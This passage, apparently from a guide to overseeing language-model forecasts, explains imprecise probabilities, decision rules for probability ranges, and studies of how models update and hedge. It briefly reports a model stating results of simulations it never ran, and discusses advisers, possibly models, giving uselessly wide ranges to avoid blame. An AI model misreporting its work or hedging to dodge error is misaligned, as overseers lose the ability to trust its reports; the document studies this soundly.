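Now suppose someone learns that the coin shows heads exactly if the claim is true. Only two combinations remain, "true and heads" and "false and tails", and their probabilities add up to 1/2. The probability of heads is therefore x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x, so it goes from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0 and 1. Learning instead that the coin shows heads exactly if the claim is false would give 1 − x, which has the same vacuous range.

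*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when dilation occurs. A necessary condition is that the evidence raises the event's probability under some distributions in the set and lowers it under others. The upper probability can rise only if the evidence raises the event's probability under the distribution that gives the new maximum, and the lower probability can fall only if the evidence lowers it under the distribution that gives the new minimum. Here, the evidence raises the probability of heads under the distributions with x above 0.5 and lowers it under those with x below 0.5.

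Roger White gave a vivid example in 2010. Someone who knows whether a claim is true writes the claim and its negation on opposite faces of a fair coin, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You see the coin land with the claim facing up. White objects that the writing seems to give you no reason to change your 0.5 for heads. You also knew before the toss that you would lose your precise opinion whichever face came up, and it is odd to start from 0.5 while foreseeing that. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note a related conflict with the Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

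Jim Joyce, who defends imprecise opinions, replies that the writing is evidence about the toss. If you had given the claim a probability of 0.9, seeing it face up should have raised heads to 0.9. If you have no idea how probable the claim is, you don't know how strong the evidence is or whether it favors heads or tails, which is different from knowing that it is irrelevant. Keeping heads at 0.5 would also force you to give exactly 0.5 to a claim you know nothing about, because once you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, the two must have the same probability.

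Joyce's reply is more convincing in an ordinary case. Suppose a regulator approves half of all mergers, and a court in another country has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 of ruling for the companies. The overseer first treats the two decisions as independent, then learns from a reliable leak that they will match. By the same calculation, the probability of approval widens from 0.5 to a range of 0.2 to 0.8. Few people would insist on the old base rate here, and the wider range gives the overseer good reason to find out more about the court. However, *Divisive conditioning* (1997) found that dilation can persist in some models even as the sample grows without limit.

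### Ranges that never narrow

A credal set can also start so wide that no amount of evidence narrows it, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose an overseer wants the probability that the next merger of a certain type will close and treats such mergers as repeated trials with a fixed but unknown chance of success. A common family of opinions about that chance is the beta distributions. Each has two positive parameters, a and b, and works as if the forecaster had already seen a successes and b failures. After k successes in n real trials, the probability of success on the next one is

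(a + k)/(a + b + n).

An overseer with no information might include every beta distribution in the credal set. The probability of success on the first trial then ranges from 0 to 1. After 7 successes in 10 trials, the distribution that started with a = 1,000,000 and b = 1 still gives a probability above 0.9999, and the one that started with a = 1 and b = 1,000,000 gives less than 0.0001. After a million trials, distributions with even larger parameters have the same effect. Each distribution's probability would eventually approach the observed frequency, but the set always contains other distributions that the evidence has hardly changed.

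The problem does not depend on beta distributions. If the doctor's set had contained every probability of illness between 0 and 1, multiplying the odds by 9 would have left the set unchanged. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that inertia is widespread and hard to avoid without giving up the reason for using such sets, which was to respect the evidence. Xu (2025) adds in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* that a person's final opinion may depend on whether they thought of a new possibility before or after the evidence arrived, even if they end up with the same information. Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of credal sets does not have the problem.

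### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed one such set. For two outcomes, his imprecise Dirichlet model includes only the beta distributions whose parameters add up to a fixed number, s. (Dirichlet distributions extend the beta family to more than two outcomes.) The imaginary trials can then be all successes, all failures or any mixture, but there are always s of them. After k successes in n trials, the bounds are

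lower = k/(n + s), upper = (k + s)/(n + s).

With 7 successes in 10 trials and s = 2, the range is 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.58 to 0.75.

| Data | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 successes in 10 | 0 to 0.09 | 0 to 0.17 |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| 70 successes in 100 | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.69 to 0.71 |

Walley also wanted the answer not to depend on how someone lists the possible outcomes. In his example, one of the first six marbles drawn from a bag with unknown contents is red. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior over four colours gives a probability of 0.2 that the next marble is red, but one who lists only "red" and "not red" gives 0.25. With s = 2, the imprecise model gives a range of 0.125 to 0.375 under either list. The software guide *Imprecise Dirichlet Model* gives a range of 0.143 to 0.286 for s = 1.

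An overseer who chooses a value of s does not start from complete ignorance. Lecture notes from NC State (2022) call the set of priors "almost vacuous", but the priors still constrain some predictions. Before any data, the model with s = 2 places no constraint on the probabilities for the first trial, but it gives a probability of at most 1/3 to the first two trials having different results. For a fair coin, that probability is 1/2. The model therefore excludes the view of anyone who is already fairly sure that the process resembles a fair coin, even though no evidence justifies the exclusion. An overseer who uses the model should state s and check whether the decision changes between s = 1 and s = 2.

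The range also leaves out ordinary sampling error, so the true long-run rate can easily lie outside it. If 12 of 20 similar mergers closed, the model with s = 2 gives 0.55 to 0.64, while the likelihood method adapted from Hofman and colleagues gave 0.38 to 0.79. Each distribution in Walley's set averages over all possible long-run rates, so the width of the range measures only how much the choice of prior matters.

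### The martingale property

If a forecaster conditions correctly, today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's, so they can't expect to revise up or down on average. This is called the martingale property. Suppose a model assigns a merger a probability of 0.45, and the regulator's preliminary finding is equally likely to be good or bad. If the model would move to 0.70 after a good finding and 0.40 after a bad one, the average is 0.55, and its current forecast should already be 0.55. The expected-evidence check of Paleka and colleagues tests the same relation before the news arrives.

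The property holds for each distribution in a credal set but not for the bounds. In the coin example, the lower probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0 whatever the person learns, even though they update correctly. Only half of the test therefore applies to bounds, since conditioning can make a lower bound fall on every possible finding but can't make it rise on every one. If it did, the expected updated probability under the distribution at the old lower bound would be higher than the current one. So if a model's ranges would narrow at both ends after either finding, the model isn't updating by conditioning.

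### How language models revise their forecasts

Tests have found that language models change their beliefs both too little and too much. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examined models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 as they reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers. A second model estimated the belief expressed at each step, and the study regressed the change in belief on the earlier belief. The slope should be zero, but it was positive in 51 of 54 setups, so the models tended to move further towards whichever side they already favoured. On forecasting questions the slope averaged 0.037, which means a belief of 0.9 rose by about 0.03 more per step than a belief of 0.1. Setups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores. The study tested how models reason over information they already have, not how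 they respond to outside evidence.

By contrast, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found that five leading models all overreacted to real incoming data, most of all to the first results. The models chose batches of experiments in seven datasets from chemistry and protein engineering, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. They showed the same pattern whether the prompt named the chemicals, only described them or removed the chemistry altogether. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports similar overreaction when Qwen3-32B forecast artificial time series. The error was largest where shocks faded quickly, so that the latest value deserved the least attention, and people make the same mistake.

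Akke and colleagues also corrected a bias in the usual regression, which makes even a perfect forecaster look overreactive if its beliefs are measured with noise. A reading that happens to be too high will usually be followed by a lower one. Suppose true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions and each reading has an independent error of 0.10. The slope for a perfect forecaster is then −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2, far larger in magnitude than the effect He and colleagues found. This noise pushes the slope down, so it can't explain their positive slopes. An overseer can avoid the bias by taking two separate readings of the first forecast, using one to predict the change and the other to calculate it.

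A model's probabilities can also change without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Someone who keeps asking for the latest forecast in one long chat could mistake this drift for a response to new evidence.

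Models do much better when the prompt contains all the probabilities. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models the exact chance of each result. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but reported results from simulations it had never run. It matched the ideal Bayesian once it could run Python code.

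General ability and training both seem to help models update on evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with the theorem. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had to infer a traveller's preferences from past choices of flights. A model trained on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the flights travellers actually chose. Models apparently learn more about handling uncertainty from the Bayesian's recommendations, including its reasonable mistakes, than from the correct answers.

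### Comparing the updated range with a fresh one

When a model often revises its forecasts, an overseer can get each new range either by conditioning the old range on the new evidence or by asking the model again with that evidence included in the documents. Comparing the two ranges is another test of the model's consistency. *BASIL* (2025) applies this test to point probabilities by comparing the probability a model states after seeing the evidence with the one its other answers imply.

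Suppose the merger range is 0.3 to 0.6 and the regulator will soon publish a preliminary finding. Before it appears, the overseer asks in separate chats how likely a favourable finding is if the merger will eventually close and if it will not. The overseer asks in advance because a model that has seen the finding may adjust these answers to fit. If the answers are 0.75 and 0.25, a favourable finding triples the odds, and the updated range is 0.56 to 0.82. The overseer then asks for a fresh range in new chats and divides the new odds by the old odds at each end.

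| Fresh range | Implied change in odds | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.80 | About 3 times | The two methods agree |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 7 to 13 times | Overreaction, or other news in the documents |
| 0.33 to 0.62 | About 1.1 times | The model has largely ignored the finding |

A mismatch does not show which answer is wrong. Potash found that forecasts assembled from a model's other answers were closer to the truth than its direct forecasts in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. This slightly favours the fresh range, but fresh forecasts have weaknesses too. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events or changed how they interpreted the question.

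The overseer should first average the forecasts from several chats to rule out noise, and then look for anything else that changed between the two dates. If nobody had considered that kind of evidence, such as a rival bid, the fresh range should replace the old one, since conditioning can't add possibilities that the old set left out. The fresh range should also replace the old one if the old one was vacuous, because updating it would change nothing. If the overseer finds no explanation, they should report the span of both ranges and treat the model's next revision with suspicion.

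Over many questions, a model's revisions provide evidence of how well it updates long before any outcome is known. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) develops a formal test of a series of forecasts for one event, using only the revisions. A simpler test is to record the model's best estimates for fifty or more unrelated questions on two dates and run the regression with the correction for noise. A positive slope suggests that the model gives too much weight to its earlier estimates, and a negative slope suggests that it gives too much weight to new evidence.

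## Deciding and advising with a credal set

A probability range complicates a decision only if the best option changes somewhere inside it. Suppose a company can pay $30,000 for a backup supplier, which would avert a $100,000 loss if its main supplier failed. If the main supplier fails with probability p, the expected loss without the backup is $100,000 × p, while the backup always costs $30,000. These are equal when p is 0.3, so the company should buy the backup if p is higher and go without it if p is lower.

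The table shows what each decision rule recommends for two ranges that a model might give. It includes Γ-maximax, which picks the option with the best possible expected value and is the optimistic counterpart of Γ-maximin.

| Rule | Range 0.2 to 0.5 | Range 0.35 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Either option | Buy |
| Maximality | Either option | Buy |
| Interval dominance | Either option | Buy |
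| Γ-maximin | Buy | Buy |
| Γ-maximax | Go without | Buy |

With the range 0.2 to 0.5, going without has an expected cost between 20 and 50, while the alternative costs 30. Going without is cheaper at 0.2 and more expensive at 0.5, so the first three rules allow either option. Γ-maximin selects the alternative because its worst case is 30 rather than 50. Γ-maximax selects going without because its best case is 20 rather than 30. With the range 0.35 to 0.5, going without has an expected cost of at least 35, so all the rules select the alternative.

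In general, if protection costs C and averts a loss of L, its expected benefit at probability p is Lp − C. This rises with p and is zero only at p = C/L, the decision threshold. If the backup averted only 60 of the 100, for example, the threshold would be 30/60, or 0.5. If the threshold lies outside the range, the benefit has the same sign at every probability in the range, and the overseer can ignore the range's width.

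This test can show that an incoherent forecast is harmless. The answers of 0.6 for the merger closing and 0.7 for it not closing put the probability of failure between 0.4 and 0.7. A planner who can pay 30 to avert a loss of 100 if the merger fails should pay whenever that probability is above 0.3, so the contradiction doesn't affect the decision. If protection cost 50, the threshold would be 0.5, and the decision would depend on which answer was right.

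Interval dominance can leave a choice open even when the threshold lies outside the range. Suppose the backup averts 80 of the 100, so its expected cost is 30 + 20p and the threshold is 0.375. For a range of 0.4 to 0.6, the backup costs 38 to 42 and going without costs 40 to 60. These cost ranges overlap, so interval dominance allows both options. But the backup lowers the expected cost by 80p − 30, which is between 2 and 18, so it is the better option at every probability in the range. Overseers should therefore calculate the difference in expected cost between two options at each probability instead of comparing their separate cost ranges.

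### Comparing the rules

The differences between the rules are clearer when there are more options. Suppose the range is again 0.2 to 0.5, and the company has two further options. It can buy half a backup, or it can buy no backup and pay 5 for a warning system that would sound too late to help.

| Option | Expected cost | At 0.2 | At 0.5 | Rules that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full backup | 30 | 30 | 30 | All except Γ-maximax |
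| No backup | 100p | 20 | 50 | All except Γ-maximin |
| Half backup | 18 + 50p | 28 | 43 | Maximality, interval dominance |
| No backup, useless warning | 5 + 100p | 25 | 55 | Interval dominance |

The half backup is cheaper than the full one only if p is below 0.24, and cheaper than no backup only if p is above 0.36. It is therefore never the cheapest option, which means it is not E-admissible. The half backup is still maximal, because neither alternative is cheaper across the whole range. If one probability in the range is correct and the company doesn't know which, the half backup is certainly not the best choice. If the evidence supports no single probability, it may be a reasonable compromise.

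The useless warning adds 5 to the cost whatever happens. Chandler shows in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that interval dominance can allow an option that is worse than another in every outcome, while the other four rules never do. Interval dominance is therefore suitable only for a quick first pass.

Γ-maximin fits a common pattern of choices that no single distribution can explain. Daniel Ellsberg described the pattern using an urn like the earlier one, with a third of the marbles red and the rest blue or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on yellow, but would also rather bet on "yellow or blue" than on "red or blue". Under a single distribution, the first preference requires the probability of yellow to be below 1/3, and the second requires it to be above 1/3. Γ-maximin recommends both preferred bets because their probabilities are known to be 1/3 and 2/3, while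 the probability of yellow could be as low as 0 and that of "red or blue" as low as 1/3.

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. When linear constraints define the credal set, a linear program can find an option's lowest or highest expected value.

| Rule | Role of the worst case | Options left | Linear programs for ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Decides the choice | Usually one | 10 |
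| Γ-maximax | None | Usually one | 10 |
| E-admissibility | No special role | Often several | 10, with extra constraints |
| Maximality | No special role | At least as many as E-admissibility | Up to 90 |
| Interval dominance | Sets the cut-off | At least as many as maximality | 20 |

An overseer can use maximality or E-admissibility to remove the bad options, then decide separately how cautious to be about the rest. Using Γ-maximin from the start combines these steps and hides how much of the recommendation comes from caution.

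### Elga's two bets

Decision rules that permit several options can go wrong when decisions come one after another. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose probability for an event H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. They know they will be offered a bet against H and then, soon after, a bet on H, and will learn nothing about H in between.

| | H happens | H does not happen | Expected gain if H has probability 0.1 | Expected gain if H has probability 0.8 |
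|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against H | −10 | +15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet on H | +15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 | 5 | 5 |

Each bet has a positive expected gain under some distributions and a negative one under others. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility therefore allows the person to refuse both, even though accepting both would pay 5 for certain. Someone with a precise probability would never refuse both, because the bet against H is favourable below 0.6 and the bet on H is favourable above 0.4. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

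The same thing could easily happen in an organisation. Two departments, each offered a different contract, might consult the same forecast, see that their own contract could have a negative expected value, and turn it down. The organisation would then miss a certain profit from holding both contracts, which neither department could see.

Elga rejects several ways to keep the range while ruling out the double refusal. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 0.45, which makes both bets favourable. Elga objects that a ticket paying $100 if H happens would then be worth exactly $45, and evidence too vague to support a precise probability should also be too vague to support a precise price. This objection is weaker if the overseer uses the midpoint only as a convention.

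Another proposal is that making a choice narrows the agent's range of probabilities. Refusing the bet against H would then leave only probabilities of at least 0.6, which make the bet on H attractive. Elga replies that a choice isn't evidence about H, just as putting on a raincoat is no reason to expect rain. But Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that it can be rational to move arbitrarily from an imprecise opinion to a precise one, though never from a precise opinion to an imprecise one. If so, the agent could settle on a probability before the first bet and use it for both.

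The person could also plan to accept the bet on H if they refuse the bet against it. Elga objects that after the refusal, the bet on H has the same payoffs as it would if the bet against H had never been offered. Someone who cares only about money therefore has no reason to treat the two situations differently. Defenders of planning answer that people who keep to their plans do better overall.

### Looking ahead and accepting the cost

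Γ-maximin avoids the double refusal if the person thinks ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, calculates the lowest expected total gain for each combination of choices:

| | Accept the bet on H | Refuse the bet on H |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting the bet against H | 5 | −5 |
| After refusing the bet against H | −7.5 | 0 |

A person who follows Γ-maximin will accept the bet on H if they accepted the bet against it, and refuse it otherwise. They can predict this, so their first decision is between a certain gain of 5 and nothing, and they accept both bets. Elga (2012) concedes this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Chandler proves more generally that Γ-maximin leads to accepting at least one bet if the person expects to follow the rule later and knows their opinion about H will not change. E-admissibility, maximality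 and interval dominance still permit refusing both bets, because they do not determine whether the person will accept the second.

Mahtani objects that people with imprecise opinions bet in unstable ways, so they can't reliably predict their own later choices. This is less of a problem for an organisation that writes its rule down and applies it mechanically. But foresight helps only if the person knows in advance that both bets will be offered. If the bet on H comes as a surprise, Γ-maximin leads them to refuse both.

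Another drawback of Γ-maximin, which Elga points out, is that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose someone can choose between a ticket that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and a guaranteed 40. The ticket has an expected value of 50, so they would choose it. But if they first receive evidence that dilates the probability of heads to the range 0 to 1, as in White's coin example, the ticket's worst expected value falls to 0 and they take the 40. If they know this in advance, then under Γ-maximin they should pay up to 10 to avoid the evidence.

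Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both bets. If several distributions are permissible, he sees no obligation to use the same one for both decisions. Chandler adds that the person never chooses directly between taking both bets and taking neither, so the usual rule against choosing a dominated option does not apply.

An overseer's best reply is probably to evaluate related decisions together whenever possible. If someone compares all four combinations of the bets at the start, accepting both yields 5 more than refusing both under every distribution, so none of the five rules permits refusing both. Elga's argument then applies only to opportunities that nobody foresaw or that different people handled separately. That is a drawback of using ranges, but it doesn't show that the evidence supported a precise probability.

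### Precise credences about imprecise evidence

A range can be as arbitrary as a point. If the evidence about the supplier is too vague to support 0.35 over 0.36, it is probably also too vague to support the range 0.2 to 0.5 over 0.2 to 0.51. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, thinks the most natural response for defenders of ranges is to weight each probability in the range, with less weight near the ends. But the weighted average is then a single probability that someone could act on.

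Carr therefore proposes keeping a precise credence (degree of belief) in the event and representing the vagueness of the evidence separately, as uncertainty about which credence the evidence supports. For example, the company might put some weight on 0.2 being the right probability and the rest on 0.5. If it acts on the weighted average, it should buy the backup unless 0.2 gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

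Joyce argues that precise credences commit people to absurdly specific opinions. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and treats every bias as equally likely. They must then give a probability of 17/101 to fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses. This is just over the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die, so they should slightly prefer to bet on the coin. Carr replies that they can have this credence while doubting that the evidence supports it, and without thinking that betting on the die would clearly be a mistake.

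Carr's proposal avoids indecision but doesn't determine which precise credence to adopt. It works best when the overseer has some basis for the weights, such as the past accuracy of two models that disagree. Without one, the weights may be no easier to justify than a direct guess. The ends of a range are arbitrary too, but this often makes no practical difference. With a threshold of 0.3, an upper bound of 0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.51, though the difference between 0.29 and 0.31 matters a lot.

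### When the range leaves the decision open

If the threshold lies inside the range, the overseer can first look for more evidence. At best, the evidence would show for certain whether the main supplier will fail, and the company would buy the backup only if it needed it. The expected cost would then be 30p, which is between 15 and 24 less than the cost of buying the backup immediately. A company that would otherwise buy it immediately should therefore never pay more than 24 for evidence.

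A reversible option can remove the indecision. Suppose the backup supplier will hold its offer for a week for a fee of 3, and the main supplier will publish its accounts during that week. Weak accounts would raise the probability of failure to 0.6, and strong accounts would lower it to 0.1. The company knows only that the probability of weak accounts is between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives the original range of 0.2 to 0.5 for failure. If the company waits, it will buy the backup only if the accounts are weak.

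| Option | Expected cost if weak accounts have probability 0.2 | Expected cost if weak accounts have probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 30 | 30 |
| Go without | 20 | 50 |
| Wait a week | 17 | 29 |

Waiting is cheaper than either alternative across the whole range, so every rule except interval dominance selects it. This assumes that the main supplier will not fail during the week.

The overseer can also refer the case to a person. This is useful if that person has information the model lacks or has the authority to decide how much risk the company should take. The person needs to see the range, the reasons for its width, and the threshold, because the range alone would leave them just as undecided.

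If nobody can wait or investigate, the overseer needs a decision rule and should choose it before seeing the forecast. Otherwise, people can pick the rule that supports the choice they already prefer, citing Γ-maximin to justify the backup or Γ-maximax to justify going without it. Singh and colleagues argue that forecasters can't resolve this kind of indecision without giving up their uncertainty, so the decision-maker has to supply the preference.

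The right rule depends partly on how many similar decisions there are. Suppose a company uses a hundred unrelated suppliers, each with a probability of failure between 0.1 and 0.4. Under Γ-maximin, it buys a backup for every supplier, at a total cost of 3,000. If it uses the midpoint, 0.25, it buys no backups and loses 2,500 if 25 suppliers fail or 4,000 if 40 do. A large company might reasonably use the midpoint, but a company that one failure could bankrupt has a stronger reason to use Γ-maximin.

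### Ranges that protect the adviser

An adviser can use wide ranges to avoid ever being wrong. Schervish and colleagues describe a bookmaker who must quote prices to a customer who already knows the result. Any single price strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees the customer a profit. If the bookmaker may quote separate buying and selling prices, the safe choice is to buy at 0 and sell at 1, which is the vacuous range. The bookmaker then can't lose money, but the prices reveal nothing about their opinion.

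Human advisers have similar incentives. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, reports that people hedge partly to avoid blame. Confident speakers seem persuasive at first but lose credibility when they prove wrong, while trust in people who hedge is more resilient. A model could also learn to hedge this way if its training penalized visible errors more than unhelpful answers.

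Calibration checks cannot detect an adviser that gives vacuous ranges, because those ranges always pass. The overseer can also count how often the adviser's ranges exclude the decision threshold. If two advisers are equally well calibrated, one whose ranges exclude the threshold in 30 of 40 decisions is more useful than one whose ranges exclude it in five. The count shouldn't be the only target, since an adviser could raise it by giving ranges that are too narrow.

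It also helps to question the bound that affects the decision. If a model puts the probability of the supplier's failure between 0.1 and 0.9 and the decision threshold is 0.3, the upper bound is irrelevant. The overseer can ask what evidence makes a probability below 0.3 defensible. If the model can't give any, the lower bound may only reflect a margin that the model routinely adds, and the overseer should ask for the range again in new chats.

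### How people respond to ranges

Experiments suggest that giving a range does not make an adviser look incompetent. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which a total of 4,806 people made forecasts after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. People preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but they did not dislike advice that gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was more likely than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that they disliked it when an apparently confident adviser added "probably".

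Ranges may even make advice more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were more inclined to use an adviser's forecast instead of their own when it came with a confidence interval. This was true in all but one of their studies, though not every difference was statistically significant. An overseer can therefore express doubt by giving a range and explaining it, without apologising for it.

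These experiments used ranges for quantities, such as a score or a price, so they are only indirect evidence about ranges of probabilities. People may find "between 40 and 52 dollars" easier to understand than "a probability between 0.2 and 0.5". Advice can also be persuasive without being good, and people might put too much trust in a range that is too narrow.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy instead. In *AI-augmented predictions*, they asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with help from a language-model assistant. One assistant was meant to give advice like a superforecaster's, and another was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates. Both improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a control group, which used a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

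The quality of advice may still matter, even though the overconfident assistant also improved forecasts. One question had an unusually large effect on the results, and without it the improvements were 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the overconfident one. This difference comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. The trial compared whole assistants, so it doesn't show whether people forecast better with a range than with a point.

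### Verbal hedges

Readers have to choose their own numbers for words such as "possible" and "unlikely". Ulmer and colleagues report studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. If the company with a threshold of 0.3 were told that "the supplier may possibly fail", some readers would buy the backup and others would not. The stakes also affect the meaning. People took "possible" to indicate a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common.

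Language models use words like "unlikely" and "possible" roughly as people do, with some consistent differences. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign percentages to 11 such expressions and compared the answers with combined results from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did. But they gave "possible" an average of about 51%, compared with 37% for people, and most also gave higher numbers than people did for "unlikely" and "improbable".

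A reader may underestimate a risk that a model reports in words. Suppose a model uses "unlikely" for a probability of 0.25, and a reader takes it to mean 0.18. If protection is worth buying when the probability is above 0.2, the reader will wrongly decline it, even though the model's probability was correct.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a percentage, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a separate query what percentage that phrase meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Llama 3 8B missed by 27.7, worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50%. Passing a forecast between models in words could therefore add a large error, especially with small models.

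Outcomes can show what probabilities a model's hedges correspond to. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a table of the average probabilities people assign to 115 expressions to turn hedges in answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into confidence scores. The scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. Learning separate values for each model from its right and wrong answers worked better. An overseer with enough resolved forecasts could also learn values for each model, but asking the model for numbers is easier.

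When the overseer passes a range on to someone else, it should come with the threshold, a recommendation and the reason for it. For the backup supplier, the advice might read:

> The probability that the main supplier will fail is between 0.2 and 0.5. The backup is worth buying if this probability is above 0.3, so the forecast does not settle the decision. We recommend paying 3 to hold the offer for a week, because the main supplier's accounts are due on Thursday. If the offer cannot be held, we recommend buying the backup, because our policy is to limit the worst expected cost.
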